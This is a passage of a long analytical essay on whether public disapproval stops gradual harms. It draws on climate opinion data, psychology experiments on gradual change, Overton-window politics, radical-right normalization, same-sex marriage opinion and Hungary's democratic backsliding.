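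Heat records provide a test outside the laboratory, since a day either breaks the record for its date or doesn't. Whether it does depends largely on luck. Three days at 100 °F in Philadelphia would break no records in the first week of July but three in the last. Hyde and Albarracín (2023), in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, used this to compare people in counties with similar temperatures but different numbers of records. In their survey of 1,605 Americans, those whose counties had broken more records in 2022 were more likely to think that excessive heat across the country had got worse. But the average respondent's seven record days moved the answer by only about 0.06 points on a five-point scale, and records had no significant effect on belief in climate change.

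### Worry that doesn't depend on the weather

Moore and colleagues concluded that rising temperatures alone may not produce widespread support for cutting emissions. The tweets are not enough to support this conclusion. The number of comments shows how unusual a temperature seems, but someone who has stopped remarking on hot summers may still worry about climate change because of what scientists and journalists report.

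Some evidence suggests that recent weather affects opinion. In a simple comparison of US counties, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how unusual temperatures were relative to the moving baseline, even after they accounted for total warming since the 1980s. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that most Americans noticed an unusually warm winter in 2012, 2016 and 2017, and that the share who worried "a great deal" about climate change was at least five points higher in each of those years than in the year before. But three winters are a small sample, and other events in those years may also have affected concern.

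The longer trend in concern fits the theory less well. The share of Americans who expected global warming to threaten their way of life rose from 25% in 1997 to 45% in March 2026. In the same 2026 poll, 44% worried a great deal about it, close to the record of 46% and well above the 25% in 2011. If concern depended on the weather seeming strange, and people got used to strange weather within five years, concern should not have kept climbing for decades.

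The parties have also moved apart. Since 2017, an average of 69% of Democrats have worried a great deal, up from 49% in 2009–2016, while the Republican average has dropped from 15% to 11%. Messages from politicians and the news are a likelier cause than local weather. Democrats and Republicans live in different places, but the differences in weather are hardly large enough to explain opposite trends.

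*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating climate opinion and policy. The simulated people judged the weather against either a fixed or a moving baseline. When the baseline was fixed, everyone eventually favoured climate policy, even if weather influenced opinion only slightly. When it moved, some years seemed cool, and opponents who gave more weight to evidence on their own side could take those years as proof that they were right. But when the researchers fitted the model to actual opinion in nine rich countries from 2013 to 2020, people's own perception of the climate appeared to have played a relatively small part.

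Extreme events don't necessarily change this, even if people notice them. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of the share of each population exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather. For five of the seven, exposure did not predict support for climate policy. The links for wildfires and heavy rain disappeared when the researchers added further controls. People who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more supportive, although supporters may be more willing to assign that blame. The researchers also couldn't tell which respondents had been through an event themselves.

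People can even talk less about a problem as they worry more about it. In April 2026, 66% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming, according to Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026). But only 17% heard people they knew talk about it at least once a month, down from a peak of 25% in 2021–22. The share who heard about it in the media that often had fallen from 57% to 39%. Many people who worry may not realize how many others do, which weakens the third link of the safeguard, learning that others agree.

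Widespread worry hasn't protected climate policy either. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), which reports on a Pew poll from March 2026, notes that policies to lower emissions "have been reversed quickly" in Donald Trump's second term. The reversals were fast and public, so a moving baseline can't explain why disapproval failed to stop them. The poll suggests a political reason, since 87% of Democrats but only 31% of Republicans wanted the government to do more about climate change. A Republican administration could therefore undo the policies without angering most of its own voters.

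## Laboratory experiments on small steps

Laboratory experiments can test how people react when the same harm arrives at different speeds, which records of fish catches and temperatures can't show. Researchers bring two groups to the same end point, one faster than the other, and compare how many people object. In the best-known experiment of this kind, people approved inflated figures more than twice as often when the inflation was gradual, but one of the two researchers who ran it no longer believes the result.

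### Approving inflated estimates

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people to do something like an auditor's job. In each of 16 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a jar of pennies and an estimate of how much money it held. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. The jar always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. Both groups saw the same estimates from then on.

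Like auditors paid by their clients, the participants had a reason to be lenient. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but each approval had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was more than 10% off. Knowingly approving a false estimate of $14 therefore earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in penalties, for a small net gain. Both groups had the same incentive, so it can't explain a difference between them.

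Over the last six rounds, the gradual group approved 52% of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group approved 24%. The gap was already present in round 11, when the rates were 26% and 3%. By round 16 they were 61% and 37%, so some people who had rejected the sudden jump seemed to be getting used to it. The gradual group's approvals also more than doubled between rounds 11 and 12, although the estimate stayed at $14. The new photograph in each round might explain that increase, but a slow shift in standards wouldn't.

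In a second experiment, 74 people approved estimates for 12 rounds and then made their own, with payment for accuracy. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, so slow inflation seemed to have distorted people's judgement a little. In round 12, 59% of the gradual group had approved an estimate of $14. Anyone who honestly thought that estimate was within 10% of the truth had to believe the jar held at least $12.73. The group's own estimates averaged less than that, so many of those who approved $14 probably doubted it.

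These figures now deserve little weight. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He posted this on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report the source of the data in their joint papers. The statement doesn't give the size of the replication, so it is hard to judge how decisive the failure was.

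Gino helped collect the data for all four studies in the paper. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) introduced evidence of fraud in four other papers that she co-wrote. Gino denies falsifying data. In 2025 she became the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). Because the fraud allegations concerned different papers, the reason to discount the 2009 result is the failed replication.

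Even a successful replication would have left the cause unclear. The gradual group had seen nine inflated estimates before round 11 and the abrupt group had seen none, so the groups differed in exposure as well as pace. There are also at least three reasons why people might accept in steps what they would reject at once. Each step may be too small to perceive. People may perceive it but judge it only against the last step or other recent cases. Or they may feel committed by their earlier approvals. These causes call for different remedies. A picture of the starting point helps people who can't see the change or have lost their standard of comparison, but people who are defending their earlier decisions may need to hand the next one to someone else.

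### Changes too slow to see

The clearest evidence that people can miss a slow change comes from experiments on vision. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (2000), Simons, Franconeri and Reimer showed people photographs in which an object gradually faded or changed colour over 12 seconds. Viewers often missed the change even when they were looking for one. A sudden change creates a flicker that draws the eye to it, but a slow fade doesn't, so viewers have to compare the scene with their memory of how it began.

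Gino and Bazerman cited this research and suggested that people might overlook a gradual decline in honesty in a similar way. But the comparison with their own experiment is loose, because participants could read each estimate as it rose from $10.37 to $10.84 to $11.21 over three consecutive rounds.

Failing to notice an object fade also differs from coming to accept a harm. Viewers would see the change at once if they had the first and last photographs side by side, and the experiment gives no evidence that they had changed their minds about what should be there.

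### When threats become rare

People can also see every case clearly and still change their standard for what counts as bad. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces, one at a time, and asked whether each was a threat. The faces ranged from not very threatening to very threatening. The share from the threatening half of the range stayed at 50% for some students but fell to 6% for the others, who began to see threats in faces they would earlier have called harmless.

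The same thing happened when 84 students judged proposals for scientific studies. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would make them itch and tell them it was a natural remedy for itching. In a simpler version with blue and purple dots, the standard shifted even when the researchers told students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who were most consistent.

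One explanation is range–frequency theory, which Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe as influential. According to this theory, people judge a case partly by its position between the mildest and most extreme cases they have seen, and partly by how many of those cases were milder. In a simple version, the perceived severity J is

J = wR + (1 − w)F,

where R is the position in the range, from 0 to 1, F is the share of recent cases that were milder, and w is the weight on the range. Suppose w is ½ and a face lies exactly in the middle, so that R is 0.5. While half of all faces come from the threatening half, F is 0.5 and so is J. Once only 6% do, F rises to 0.94 and J to 0.72. The face is the same, but it now looks worse than nearly everything around it.

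Suppose people call a face a threat whenever J is above 0.6, and the faces are spread evenly within each half of the range. The table compares these people with others who keep the standard they had when threats were common.

| Faces from the threatening half | Faces called a threat, moving standard | Faces called a threat, fixed standard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 6% | 22% | 5% |

As threatening faces become rarer, people whose standard shifts become more likely to judge any given face threatening. They still judge fewer faces threatening in total, but far more than they would have under their old standard. Levari and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason people think the world is getting worse when many social problems have declined.

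The example shows worsening conditions when read from the bottom row to the top. The share of threatening faces rises more than eightfold, as do alarms under the fixed standard, but alarms under the moving standard less than double. People still object, but much less than the change warrants. Levari and colleagues tested an increase with dots but not with faces or proposals. In an experiment with 22 students, those who saw the share of blue dots rise from 6% to 50% became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue.

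In real decline, harms often become more extreme as well as more frequent. Albrecht and Spektor cite later work by Levari in which adding more extreme examples of the rare category reduced or removed the effect of rarity. In the formula, a new worst case lowers R for everything milder. A moderate harm may therefore seem less serious both because worse harms have become common and because the worst harm has become more extreme.

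Levari and colleagues also varied the pace directly by reducing the share of blue dots either in stages or all at once. The standard shifted about equally in both groups. Only 37 students took part, but the margin of error rules out a difference larger than about a third of the whole effect. This result is weaker evidence against a moving baseline than it seems, because students in the abrupt group saw 600 more dots after the drop, which gave them plenty of time to adjust. In the earlier five-year example, too, the alarm at a sudden change soon faded.

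Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) explain that people who search pictures for a target usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a review of these experiments, found that this shift was larger when people received feedback on their answers. If this works in reverse, people who quickly learn about their mistakes might become more ready to raise an alarm as harms become common, but people get no such feedback on many slow social harms.

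The effect may also depend on what people are judging. Albrecht and Spektor cite experiments in which it appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's. In 2024, Clearer Thinking tried to replicate the result for women's bodies with 201 participants and found no significant effect. It mostly attributes this to the design, which rarely showed the ambiguous bodies that people were most likely to reclassify.

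### Milgram's switches

Commitment is the usual explanation for why small steps were so powerful in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The panel had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The other man was working with Milgram and received no shocks.

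In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts. Nobody refused before 300 volts, when the victim pounded on the wall, and the other 14 all stopped between 300 and 375. Milgram thought the sequence itself helped keep people going. A man who has just given a 285-volt shock and refuses to give 300 must ask himself why 285 was acceptable. If he continues, he can keep believing that he has done nothing wrong.

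Milgram never tested the effect of small steps by telling a separate group to start at 450 volts. In one variation, he kept the 30 switches but let participants choose the shock level, and 38 of 40 never went above 150 volts. Small steps were therefore not enough to get most people to give stronger shocks without someone telling them to increase the voltage.

A later reanalysis suggests that a step that differs in kind from the others can interrupt gradual escalation. Packer (2008), in *Identifying systematic disobedience in Milgram's obedience experiments*, combined data from eight versions of the experiment and found that people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the victim first asked to be let out. The voltage rose by 15 volts, as it did at every other step, but the victim had now withdrawn his consent. His increasingly severe expressions of pain at higher voltages had no comparable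 effect.

In one version of Milgram's experiment in which the learner asked to leave at 150 volts, 33 of 40 participants continued past that point, and 26 of those 33 went on to the end. Ignoring the first request may have committed them to ignoring the rest, or perhaps those who ignored it were more obedient from the start. Without a group that began at a high voltage, we can't tell from these numbers which explanation is right.

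Some participants may also have obeyed because they suspected that the shocks were fake. Perry and colleagues (2020) analysed unpublished records from the experiments and found that people who believed the victim was in pain were more likely to refuse. Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an Academic Scandal* points out that other experimenters have repeatedly replicated Milgram's study. These replications make his finding of obedience more credible than the penny-jar result, but they don't show that the small steps caused the obedience.

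Two experiments on people's own dishonesty compared gradual with sudden temptation and got conflicting results. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that people in one experiment cheated at double the rate when the opportunities began small and grew. The study's abstract, in *The Slippery Slope (2015)*, attributes this to moral disengagement, in which people find reasons why their usual standards don't apply. This fits the commitment explanation, because people who have excused a small offence already have an excuse for a larger one.

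*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* found the reverse in four experiments. In one of them, which Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes, 86 students played the head of a construction company. Some could first invite a public official to a banquet and later offer him a private holiday, while others could offer the holiday straight away. The odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher in the second group. If 20% of the first group had offered the holiday, for example, about 55% of the second would have done so. A minor offence evidently doesn't always make the next one easier. Both experiments also concern people who do wrong themselves, who may have more to excuse than people who watch it happen.

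### Groups, and the limits of short tasks

Small steps can also help people act together. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye and colleagues had groups play a game in which contributing money paid off only if every member contributed. Groups cooperated at high stakes more often when the stakes had risen gradually than when they had started high or jumped from low to high. Each success gave members a reason to trust that the others would contribute next time. Opponents of a harmful change might build trust in the same way, by organizing a petition before they attempt a strike.

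Offerman and van der Veen (2015) tested the frog story more directly in *How to subsidize contributions to public goods*. They subsidized contributions to a common fund, introducing the subsidy either quickly or in small steps. A large final subsidy raised contributions much more when it was introduced quickly. This supports the idea that people respond less to gradual change, although the change here was an incentive to do good rather than a harm to resist.

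All of these tasks were short, and most of the participants were strangers who had little to lose. Societies have journalists and campaigners who can use archives to remind people of an earlier state, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate how easily standards drift. They may also understate it, because participants give the task their full attention for an hour or less, while a citizen may think about a slow harm only occasionally over twenty years. Experiments on voters come closer to politics, but most of the work described here tests only whether an individual notices a change and minds it. The participants who judged penny jars, for example, couldn't see one another or find out that others were also suspicious.

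Albrecht and Spektor note that the shift in Levari's experiments could be a lasting change in people's concepts or a temporary effect of what they have just seen. If it is temporary, a few old examples might restore people's earlier standard. But someone living through a social decline, unlike a student who leaves the experiment after the last face, keeps seeing new cases that reinforce the lower standard.

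## The Overton window: how radical-right parties and same-sex marriage became acceptable

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without losing public acceptance. Joseph Overton, a vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s. People often use it to explain how extreme ideas become normal, and many believe that activists can make this happen deliberately. If so, activists could weaken public disapproval before a harmful policy is introduced by changing what people are willing to object to.

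### From a description to a technique

Overton wanted to show potential donors how a think tank that doesn't take part in elections can still influence policy, according to the Mackinac Center (2025). He arranged the possible policies on an issue from the least government interference to the most. For schooling, one end is no government involvement and the other is compulsory attendance at federally controlled schools. Virtually no American politician supports either. The policies that politicians can safely support form an unbroken range between these ends, which can move, widen or narrow.

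In Overton's version, politicians mostly follow changes in society. His colleague Lehman (2009) calls a politician who moves the window "a rare and special case", because society usually changes first, then politics, then policy. Drunk driving is one of the Mackinac Center's examples. Americans were lenient about it in 1980, when Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving after a crash killed her daughter. After decades of campaigning, every state now has tough penalties. The change was slow, but the campaigners said openly what they wanted.

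Overton never wrote the idea down, and after his death in 2003 others turned it into a technique. According to The New Republic, Lehman trained other think tanks to use it, and the commentator Josh Treviño wrote in 2006 that conservatives had deliberately moved once-radical ideas, such as school vouchers, into normal debate "step by step". In a 2010 thriller by the broadcaster Glenn Beck, a public relations expert uses the window to manipulate the country. By 2016 commentators were using the idea to explain Donald Trump's rise.

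Accounts differ on what Overton recommended. The New Republic reports that he thought it more effective to argue for an "unthinkable" idea than to ask for minor changes. The Mackinac Center advises people with unpopular ideas to build support slowly, from the ground up. Both approaches aim to persuade people that the idea is good. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* contrasts this with a "mutant" version, in which activists promote an extreme idea, whether or not it is good, to make a lesser one look moderate.

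### Do small steps or extreme demands work?

Popular accounts therefore describe two techniques. One is to ask for a little, let people get used to it, and then ask for more. The other is to demand far more than anyone will accept, so that the real aim looks reasonable by comparison.

*Gradual Policy Reforms* (Koch and Nafziger, 2024) reports an online experiment on carbon taxes. Some participants voted on a high tax straight away. Others first voted on an intermediate tax and then on whether to keep it or raise it. Koch and Nafziger thought gradual change might increase support by changing norms and correcting misperceptions, but fewer people supported the high tax when it came in two steps. Voters seemed satisfied with the intermediate tax, and their good opinion of it didn't carry over to the higher one.

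A survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, Germany and France also suggests that small steps don't always make a policy more acceptable. Savat (2020), in *New research shows international support for simple climate policy funding plans*, reports that 58% preferred climate policies with constant costs, and only 12% preferred costs that started low and rose. Policymakers had generally assumed that people would prefer rising costs.

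But both experiments made the steps visible. The survey respondents saw the whole schedule in advance, and Koch and Nafziger's participants voted on each increase. Creeping normality is supposed to work when nobody announces the total or asks for consent along the way. The results are therefore good evidence against gradualism as an open strategy for winning votes, but weak evidence about changes that people never vote on.

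The best-established evidence that extreme demands make smaller ones more acceptable comes from requests between individuals. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone asks for a large favour, gets a refusal and then asks for a smaller one. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the original 1975 experiment with 410 people on a university campus in Cologne (*Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, 2021; the sample size is from their article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists). As in 1975, people agreed to the smaller request more often if they had just refused a larger one. Hearing another small request first didn't have the same effect, so being asked twice can't explain the result.

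The usual explanation is that the smaller request feels like a concession, and people want to make one in return. This makes the result hard to apply to politics. A voter who hears an extreme proposal on television hasn't refused anybody a favour, and may not see the milder proposal as a concession, especially if it comes from a different politician.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested something closer to the political case in two experiments with a total of 2,772 people. In the first experiment, participants read about one animal rights group and then about a moderate group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group was the same for everyone, but the researchers varied the other group's agenda and tactics. Its agenda was either to improve conditions on farms or to end all human use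 of animals. Its activists either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat trucks.

Extreme tactics made the moderate group slightly more popular, but an extreme agenda had no significant effect on support for it. This doesn't support the popular theory, which is about extreme demands. The effect of tactics was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, both in this experiment and in a second one on the climate movement. In the animal rights experiment, the group that used extreme tactics lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. The conditions also favoured finding an effect, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which encourages comparison.

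Politicians who make extreme demands may lose support themselves. In Amsalem and Zoizner's *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens' Preferences*, about 2,000 Americans and 2,000 Israelis evaluated hypothetical candidates and penalized those with extreme positions, even in their own party. A commentator at Slow Boring argues that the damage can spread to allies. He says the slogan "abolish the police" made Democratic leaders want to avoid the whole subject of police reform, rather than making milder reforms look moderate. This is an interpretation of events, not a test, but it shows how an extreme demand meant to prevent backlash could provoke it.

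### Radical-right voters who stopped hiding their vote

Radical-right parties, which oppose immigration and break norms against insulting minorities, have moved from the margins of European politics into many parliaments. More people may have come to share their views, or people who already held those views may have become more willing to admit it, or both. *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support* (Valentim, 2021) separates the two explanations by comparing how people vote in secret with how they later tell a survey interviewer they voted.

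Suppose a party wins 10% of the vote, but only 8% of people in a survey say they voted for it. That means 80% of its voters admit their choice, which is about the average Valentim found for radical-right parties. Surveys didn't understate the vote for other kinds of party. If the party later wins 20% and 16% admit voting for it, it has twice as many voters, but they are no more open about their choice. If it still wins 10% and all 10% admit it, its voters have become more open without growing in number.

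Many countries give seats only to parties that win a fixed share of the vote. Valentim compared radical-right parties that had just reached this threshold with others that had just missed it. The two groups had nearly equal support, but only the first entered parliament. Out of every ten people who had voted for such a party, four or five more admitted having done so if the party had won seats than if it had not.

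The estimate is rough, since a party with 4% of the vote has only about 60 voters in a typical survey of 1,500 people. Some respondents might also have falsely claimed to have voted for a successful party, although Valentim looked for this bandwagon effect and found no evidence of it. A before-and-after comparison found a smaller effect in the same direction. When the UK Independence Party won a seat in the 2015 general election, after years of failed attempts, the share of its voters who admitted voting for it rose by about 20 percentage points.

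A party's entry into parliament could embolden its supporters because they learn from the election result how many others agree with them, or because they take a seat in a respected institution as a sign that the party's views are now legitimate. Valentim thinks legitimacy fits the data better. Everyone could learn the result on election night, yet the effect was larger among people interviewed longer after the election. A few extra votes put a party into parliament on a particular day, and people then took time to work out what they could now say. This differs from the slow habituation that people usually mean by a moving Overton window.

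Information about other people can also change behavior by itself. Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, offered Americans a chance to have money donated to an anti-immigration group. Some expected their choice to stay private, and others thought somebody might learn of it. People were less willing to donate when others might find out, but this difference disappeared among people the researchers had told that Trump was practically certain to win their state. Private willingness did not rise, so the news changed what people would do in front of others, with no sign that it made them more hostile to immigration. Valentim, describing an earlier version of the work, adds that those who heard the news were also less harsh in judging people who openly expressed anti-immigration views.

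In a summary of the research, Valentim (2022) concludes that many people had obeyed the norm against radical-right views without ever agreeing with it. Valentim calls this a "fragile norm", a term from the theorist Temi Ogunye. Such a norm seems strong until an event reveals how few people believe in it. Researchers who counted only open supporters of the radical right would have thought attitudes had suddenly changed.

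Public disapproval may be insincere, which makes it a less reliable safeguard. Surveys in many countries find that people overwhelmingly say they support democracy, yet few vote against politicians who weaken it. *Norms of Democracy, Staged Democrats, and Supply of Exclusionary Ideology* (Valentim, 2024) suggests that some of these professed supporters are "staged democrats", who say they support democracy to protect their reputation.

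Switzerland is a good place to look for hidden support for far-right positions, because its people vote on specific policies several times a year. Valentim compared the results of more than 300 referendums over 38 years with what people had said in surveys. The gap between votes and stated views was three times as large when a far-right party had endorsed a position. When referendums revealed more of this hidden support than usual, far-right parties mentioned minorities less favourably in their next election programmes. The parties seem to have learned that they had less to fear from public disapproval than they had thought. But the evidence for this is a correlation over time, and some of the gap may come from voters who changed their minds late in a campaign.

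Open support can also provoke open opposition. Research cited by Valentim (2021) found that voters became more polarized after a radical-right party entered parliament, partly because its success legitimized its views and partly because it caused a backlash. Manucci, who studies how far-right parties first break through, warns that normalization after they enter parliament "might be irreversible". Valentim's study, which is part of the evidence he cites, tested what happens when a party enters parliament but not what happens when it loses its seats, so it doesn't show whether normalization can be reversed.

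### Same-sex marriage: people changed their minds

In 1996, 27% of Americans told Gallup that the law should recognize same-sex marriages. The figure was 60% in 2015, just before the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide, and 68% in 2025. According to Slow Boring, the idea was somewhere between radical and unthinkable in 1991, but writers such as Andrew Sullivan argued for it anyway. By 2003 many people happily endorsed it, though it still wasn't a winning position in elections.

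Secret ballots suggest that many people changed their beliefs, not only what they would tell a pollster. Maine voters rejected same-sex marriage in 2009 and approved it in 2012. The two electorates weren't identical, because more people vote in presidential election years, but neither had to worry about what an interviewer would think. Generational change is too slow to explain the whole trend. Only about a third of American adults were replaced between 1996 and 2015, so replacement alone could have raised support by 33 points only if nearly everyone who died had been an opponent and nearly everyone who came of age was a supporter.

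Researchers who looked for a backlash in public opinion found little. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) used online experiments and real events to test whether advances in gay rights turned people against gay men and lesbians. It found no such effect, even among the groups that seemed most likely to react badly. Tankard and Paluck (2017) followed Americans before and after the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. People came to think that others were more supportive of it, but their own attitudes didn't change. In the short term, the ruling therefore affected people much as a radical-right party's winning a parliamentary seat does, by changing their impression of what was acceptable but not their private views.

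Opponents of same-sex marriage did cause setbacks, however. In November 2004, a year after a Massachusetts court ruled in favour of it, voters in eleven states approved constitutional bans. In 2010 Iowa voters removed three of the judges who had legalized it in their state. These events count as backlash, although average opinion kept moving toward acceptance. Organized opponents can win a vote without persuading anyone new if enough people already agree with them.

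Support for same-sex marriage has also fallen among Republicans. Gallup found that 55% of them supported it in 2021 and 2022, but only 41% did in 2025, compared with 88% of Democrats that year. Opposition can therefore grow again years after a change seems settled. The polls alone don't show whether the earlier Republican supporters changed their minds, were never sincere, or were replaced by other people who joined the party.

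Some people see the growing acceptance of same-sex marriage as a gradual harm that public disapproval should prevent. In 2014, a Russian-backed commander in the ruins of Donetsk airport told a reporter that the West had used the Overton window to make same-sex marriage acceptable and so destroy traditional values, according to the reporter's account in Coda Story. Russian state media had been saying this for years. Supporters would describe the same change as people recognizing an injustice. Opinion would follow the same curve either way, so we can't settle the argument without judging whether the change itself is good.

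The case also exposes a weakness in asking whether people would have accepted the whole change at the start. Most Americans opposed same-sex marriage in 1996, so by this test it would have looked suspect. Its defenders could say that people didn't yet know everything relevant, such as how little it would affect other people's marriages, but defenders of almost any change can say that earlier generations would have agreed if they had known more. Asking how people came to change their minds is more informative. Campaigners for same-sex marriage announced their goal decades in advance, opponents could answer them, and voters in many states had a chance to reject it. When people gradually come to accept lower fish stocks, no one has announced that as a goal, and they have had no chance to argue or vote against it.

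### Hidden preferences and sudden protest

People can hide opposition to a harmful change, just as they can hide support for an unpopular party. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. People misrepresent what they want because they would lose friends, a job or, under a dictatorship, their freedom if they told the truth. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before that person will join them. Thresholds depend on how strongly people object and how much they fear the consequences of speaking out.

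Kuran illustrates how opposition can surface suddenly with a group of ten. The version below lists how many others each person must see protesting.

| Situation | Thresholds of the ten people | People who end up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 1 |
| After one person becomes slightly bolder | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 9 |

At first, one person in a group of ten protests alone, because each of the others will join only once at least two people are protesting. Then one person's threshold drops from two to one, perhaps after an insult from an official. That person joins, the two protesters bring in a third, and so on until nine are protesting. Eight of the nine have the same thresholds as before. Anyone who measured discontent by counting protesters would have badly underestimated it the day before, and would probably conclude afterwards that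 opinion had changed overnight.

Kuran used this account to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised their leaders, their opponents and foreign experts. It also fits the Germans in Milton Mayer's book who voiced their fears only in private. In such cases, people stay silent because the safeguard fails at its third link, learning that others agree, and the silence can end quickly once they find out.

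The theory suggests that opposition to a slow change may survive for years without anyone seeing it, so a harm that has met no protest may still meet one. But the situation in the first row of the table could also last indefinitely, because it ends only when someone becomes bolder or learns something new, and a change that comes in small steps provides few occasions for either. Meanwhile, officials who mistake the silence for approval may go further than they would have dared if they had known what people thought.

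The theory is also much better at explaining protests afterwards than at predicting them. Nobody can observe all the thresholds in a country, and the two rows of the table would look almost identical in a survey even if everyone answered honestly. Secret ballots and anonymous surveys can show that many people object, but not how close those people are to saying so in public. Publishing the results may bring them closer.

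## Elected governments that weaken democracy: Hungary, a model and an experiment

Elections should solve two of the problems that let slow changes go unopposed. People vote in secret, so they can object without first finding out whether others agree. They also vote on the same day, so they don't need a shocking event to bring them together. Democratic backsliding, in which an elected government weakens democratic institutions step by step, threatens this protection because the government changes the rules by which voters could remove it. Voters who object too late may find that their votes no longer count for much.

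Hungary is the best-known recent example. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election and spent sixteen years reshaping the constitution, the media and the election law to its own advantage. In April 2026 it lost heavily under the rules it had written. Many Hungarians had objected from the start, so the main question is why their objections took so long to have an effect.

### Orbán's legal changes

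In 2010 Fidesz won 53% of the vote, which gave it 68% of the seats under the election law of the time. As Scheppele explains in *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022), a single two-thirds vote in parliament was enough to amend the constitution, so Orbán could legally change any rule that constrained him. He amended it twelve times in his first year. One amendment removed a requirement that four-fifths of parliament agree before rewriting the entire constitution. In 2011 Fidesz passed a new constitution after nine days of debate, along with hundreds of new laws.

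| Date | Change | Possible defence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | The state stops advertising in critical media, and a new council can impose ruinous fines | Governments choose where to advertise, and most countries regulate broadcasters | Critical outlets lose money, and Orbán's friends buy many of them |
| 2011 | Parliament shrinks by about half, and Fidesz redraws every district | The old parliament was large and expensive | Districts range from about 60,000 to 90,000 voters, with the largest in opposition areas |
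| Before 2014 | One round of voting replaces two | Britain elects its parliament this way | The largest party beats a divided opposition |
| Before 2014 | Ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries gain citizenship and postal votes | Many countries let citizens abroad vote | Fidesz wins about 95% of these votes |
| 2018 | Friendly owners donate more than 500 media outlets to one foundation | Owners may give away their property | Most Hungarians hear mainly the government's message |
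| 2020 | Parties with a national list must run in 71 of the 106 districts, up from 27 | The rule discourages parties that exist only on paper | Opposition parties must merge or compete with each other |
| 2021 | People may register to vote in districts where they don't live | Many people live away from their official address | A party can send supporters to close contests |

Scheppele has called the result a "Frankenstate", a monster assembled from reasonable parts. Most of the changes, judged alone, could be justified by a foreign precedent or a practical reason, but their combined effect was harder to defend. According to a study she cites, the new districts would give Fidesz ten more seats than the left if both got the same number of votes. Fidesz would also have won the 2006 election, which it lost, if these districts had been in place.

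A technical change to how votes became seats mattered even more. Hungarians vote for a local candidate and for a national party list. Under the old rules, votes for losing local candidates were added to their party's list total, to compensate parties that came second in many districts. Orbán extended this to the winners' surplus votes. If a candidate beats a rival by 400 votes to 200, the loser's party still gets 200 extra list votes, but the winner's party now gets 199, because its candidate needed only 201 to win, so the compensation almost cancels out. This change gave Fidesz five or six extra seats at each of the next three elections, and without them it would have missed a two-thirds majority every time.

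Hungary fits the pattern of gradual change less neatly than it appears to in the table. Fidesz made many of the most important changes in its first two years, openly and very quickly. The later changes were smaller, and several were responses to what the opposition had just tried. When the opposition parties learned to cooperate, for instance, Fidesz made it harder for them to do so without merging. If the small steps helped Orbán, they mainly helped him keep the advantage he had gained from the early changes.

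### Protests and withdrawals

Hungarians protested against several of the changes. In January 2012 tens of thousands demonstrated outside the Budapest opera house while the government celebrated its new constitution inside, but the constitution stayed. In 2017 large crowds marched to defend Central European University after a new law threatened its right to award American degrees. The law also stayed, and the university moved most of its teaching to Vienna. When the government tried to ban Budapest's Pride parade in 2025, a huge crowd marched anyway.

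Protesters had more success against a tax on internet data, which the government proposed in October 2014 and Orbán dropped within two weeks, after mass marches. Nearly every household would have paid it, and people could see the cost immediately. A change in how surplus votes become list seats has no immediate effect on household budgets. This fits the idea that people oppose sudden, visible losses more readily than changes to rules, but the tax was also much easier for Orbán to give up.

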